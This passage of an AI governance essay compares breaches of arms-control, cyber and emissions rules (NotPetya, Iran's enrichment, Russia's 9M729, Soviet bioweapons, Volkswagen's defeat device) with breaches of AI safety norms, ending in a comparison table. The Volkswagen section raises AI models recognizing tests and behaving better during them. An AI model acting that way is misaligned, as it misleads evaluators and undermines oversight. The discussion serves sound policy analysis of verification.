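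### A cyberattack that spread too far

On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to spread destructive software, later called NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It hit Ukrainian banks and power companies, then spread to firms around the world, including the shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

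Two years before the NotPetya cyberattack, experts from 20 governments, including Russia's, had agreed at the UN that states should not knowingly use cyber operations to damage another country's critical infrastructure. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, more than seven months after the attack, and Russia denied responsibility. The United States imposed sanctions the next month and charged six Russian officers in 2020, but no government treated NotPetya as an armed attack that would justify force.

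The cyberattack took months to attribute, and the attackers may not have meant the software to spread so far. They also used a leaked hacking tool, reportedly developed by America's National Security Agency, which could not recall it. AI incidents raise similar problems.

The main difference is that NotPetya's victims knew at once that something was wrong. Security companies could examine the victims' computers without the attackers' cooperation, and traced the outbreak to the accounting program within about a week. A developer that skips a safety test may harm nobody for years, and the evidence stays on its own computers.

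### Iran's announced breaches

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran could keep up to 300 kg of enriched uranium, at an enrichment level of no more than 3.67%. Weapons typically need about 90%. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying. From 2019 Iran broke one limit after another:

- **July 2019:** it exceeded 300 kg and began enriching to 4.5%.
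- **November 2019:** it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site.
- **January 2021:** it began enriching to 20%.
- **February 2021:** it stopped applying the agreement's extra inspection rules.
- **April 2021:** it began enriching to 60%.

Inspectors estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough by their measure for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered *snapback*, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. The sanctions returned in late September, more than six years after the first breach.

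Iran announced most of these steps in advance. It said the agreement allowed them because the United States had left, and that they were reversible. The facts were mostly clear, so the parties argued about whether Iran had broken the rules and whether the latest step was worth a crisis. Developers that publicly revise their safety policies cause similar arguments.

Snapback is a useful model. Sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Iran's friends couldn't block the sanctions, though Russia and China disputed that the Europeans had used the procedure lawfully. But snapback restored all the UN sanctions at once, which was a drastic response to exceeding a limit by a few kilograms. The Europeans waited until two months before their power to use it expired. A cumulative trigger with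 smaller penalties along the way might have suited the early breaches better.

AI has few limits as exact as 3.67%, and no inspectors with a comparable right to measure compliance.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

Even an exact limit can leave room for denial. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one. Russia said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After Washington named the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but gave its maximum range as 480 km, just below the banned range.

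In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, described how he believed Russia had developed a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful, but together they let Russia develop the weapon. A state that splits a training run among several companies would be using the same method.

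The United States could watch Russia's missile flight tests from a distance, which it can't do with an AI training run. Even so, it kept much of its evidence secret, and NATO formally backed its finding that Russia had broken the treaty only in December 2018. Russia displayed the missile's launch tube in January 2019, but the tube couldn't prove how far the missile flies. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defense launchers in Romania. The United States withdrew in August 2019, which freed both countries to build the missiles the treaty had banned.

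### The Soviet biological weapons program

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing and possessing biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own program, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. By later accounts, the whole program employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States questioned this explanation in 1980, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council. Some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible because people can catch anthrax from meat.

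A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four sites and saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts offered innocent explanations for it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story credible, then led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

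The program resembles AI development in that its equipment also had innocent uses and an insider knew what visitors could not establish. But the Soviet Union broke the whole convention at once and relied on secrecy, rather than weakening it in small steps. AI companies would find it harder to keep a secret that large, because their staff can resign, move to a competitor or talk to a reporter.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

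Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran cleanly during the test and polluted far more on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from ordinary diesel cars as they drove. Two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides. After the researchers published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators still found too much pollution. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels. It later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, and the deception cost it more than €30 billion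 in all.

AI models may also recognize tests and behave better during them. Evaluators can borrow the researchers' method by testing a model unannounced under ordinary conditions. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive regulators, whereas a model might learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. So different behavior during a test is a safety problem, but it doesn't prove that the developer is cheating. American regulators also can't withhold approval from a frontier model, because developers don't need approval to release one.

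### When the line is missing, moving or new

Most AI norms have no line as clear as a border, so the advice strategists often give, to respond to the first step across a line, fails for them. The Iran agreement suggests a partial remedy in limits that outsiders can count, such as a deadline for a report or a minimum number of weeks for testing, but none of the comparisons provides a number for "adequate safeguards". The 9M729 dispute shows that rules should also specify who measures, and how.

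The comparison with arms control also breaks down for compute thresholds. A threshold becomes obsolete as better algorithms let developers build more dangerous models with the same compute. Inspectors can then confirm that a developer is under the threshold and still miss the danger it was meant to limit. Uranium limits largely avoided this problem, since 300 kg of enriched uranium was about as dangerous in 2019 as in 2015.

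The Iran nuclear deal again offers a partial remedy. The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, so they set limits on uranium and centrifuges to meet that goal. They also restricted Iran's work on faster centrifuges. An AI agreement could state how much warning it should give, and the parties could recalculate the threshold each year. They would need to agree on the estimates behind it, which are much less certain for AI than for centrifuges. The problem is easier within one country because a government can tighten a limit on a published schedule, as the EU has done with car emissions.

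Public criticism fails when the audience doesn't recognize a breach. The Soviet Union never claimed that anthrax weapons were acceptable, so its critics only had to prove the facts. Many AI norms are so new, or have so few supporters, that critics must first persuade people that a rule exists.

The cyber comparison shows how governments might change this. When several governments jointly condemn an act and name the rule it broke, they create a precedent. After NotPetya, they condemned the attack together but didn't name the rule. The White House, for example, called the attack reckless but didn't mention the norms that governments had agreed at the UN. A widely shared norm makes a breach easier to recognize but may not prevent it. All UN members endorsed the cyber norms in 2021, but the next year, according to Western governments, Russia hacked the satellite company Viasat an hour before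 it invaded Ukraine.

### When outsiders cannot see or undo the breach

Nuclear inspectors have their own laboratories and can check a state's figures without relying on its scientists. AI companies employ many of the leading experts and control the systems that outsiders need to study, so an outside finding is less likely to settle a dispute. This is less of a problem for products on sale. In the Volkswagen case, a small university team needed only portable equipment and ordinary cars to test emissions. Evaluators can test a released model in a similar way, but not one that a company uses only internally.

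Counting objects from above also fails when permitted and forbidden work use the same machines. The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest match, but it is a discouraging one, because an accident and a defector revealed more than official visits did. Negotiators tried to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention and failed in 2001. Daley lists commercial secrecy, defensive research and export controls among the disputes that caused the failure. The case does support protecting whistleblowers, and AI inspectors would at least have computer logs to check.

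Gradual pressure works only if the offender can reverse the breach. Iran could dilute its uranium or ship it abroad, as it did with more than 11 tonnes in 2015. But no one can be sure that every copy of a stolen or published model has been deleted. Daley adds that some arms control agreements depend partly on both sides accepting rough equality and mutual vulnerability, and that a country expecting a permanent lead in AI would be unlikely to accept them.

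NotPetya suggests preparing for a leak instead of counting on recovery. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw used by the leaked tool a month before the leak, and computers with the fix were much better protected. Developers could similarly give defenders early access to a model that is good at hacking. This would help less with biological weapons, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be updated.

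Most of the breaches described so far are easier to undo than a leak. A developer can publish a late report or repeat a test that was too short, so gradual penalties still suit these breaches. It is also uncertain how long a lead in AI would last. If competitors usually catch up within months, the comparison with older arms races is less flawed.

### Is "gray zone" a useful idea at all?

Some strategists think the comparisons fail because the "gray zone" is too loose a category to explain anything. Elkus (2015), in *50 Shades of Gray*, complains that people apply the term to Russia's deniable soldiers, Chinese territorial disputes, the wars in Syria and Iraq, and Boko Haram's terrorism in Nigeria. He also argues that the idea isn't new, since any state that believes its opponent will retaliate above some threshold will try to stay below it, and older terms such as "proxy warfare" and "salami-slicing"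 already describe this.

Michael Mazarr defended the gray-zone concept in RAND's *Struggle in the Gray Zone and World Order* (2015). He conceded that people used the term confusingly and that the methods were old, but argued that campaigns at the time were unusually coherent, intentional and urgent. Elkus replied in War on the Rocks' *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here* (2015) that strategists should study an opponent's goals and spend less effort naming its behavior.

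Libiseller and Milevski (2021), in *War and Peace*, worry that leaders who think of a challenge as neither war nor peace face little political penalty for doing too little about it, and can hand it to officials as a technical problem. Milevski (2024), in *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?*, considers it a weak criticism that gray-zone methods are not new, because the better theorists never claimed they were new. He objects instead that the concept gives the defender no way to win, because it treats escalation as too dangerous even though only a confrontation can undo what the aggressor has already done.

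Maass replies that the concept identifies the defender as the one left with the hard decision. He also limits the term to aggression short of war, which would exclude several of Elkus's examples.

Critics are right that the term "gray zone" fits much of AI poorly. *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016) defines gray-zone conflict as coercive activity deliberately kept below the level of open war. A developer that openly revises its policy is not coercing anyone, and one whose tests get shorter because its staff are overworked is not deliberately staying below a threshold. Calling either a gray-zone actor would suggest hostility without evidence.

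But Maass's question about who faces the hard decision is still useful, partly because the answer can change. Volkswagen made excuses for more than a year while regulators tried to work out what was wrong. When the regulators threatened to withhold approval, Volkswagen had to explain itself or lose sales. Similarly, under snapback, Iran's opponents needed only to complain to bring back sanctions, and its friends could prevent that only with a Security Council majority and no vetoes. This partly answers Milevski, since a rule can shift the decision onto the party that broke it. But it works only if someone has the authority to apply the rule, and nobody has that authority over the White House Accord.

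### The five settings compared

| Setting | Visibility | Reversibility | Clarity of the line | Type of actor | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South China Sea | High for islands, lower for militia boats | Low in practice | Low: governments dispute the claims and what restraint requires | States and the fishing crews they use | Months to years |
| Cyber operations | High for damage, low at first for the attacker | Mixed: victims can rebuild systems but can't recall a leaked tool | Low below an armed attack | States and proxies | Hours to spread, months to attribute |
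| Nuclear and missile agreements | High for Iran while inspectors had access, disputed for the 9M729 | High for uranium, low for knowledge | High: exact limits | States | Years |
| Soviet biological weapons | Very low | Mixed: a state can destroy stocks, but others can't easily confirm it | High: a complete ban | A state posing partly as civilian industry | Two decades |
| Volkswagen | Low in the laboratory, high on the road | Mixed: a company can fix its cars but not past pollution | High: a legal limit | A company | About six years in the United States |
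| AI, for comparison | High for published documents, low for internal work | High for a late report, very low for a copied model | Mostly low, higher under SB 53 and the EU code | Companies and states | Weeks to months |
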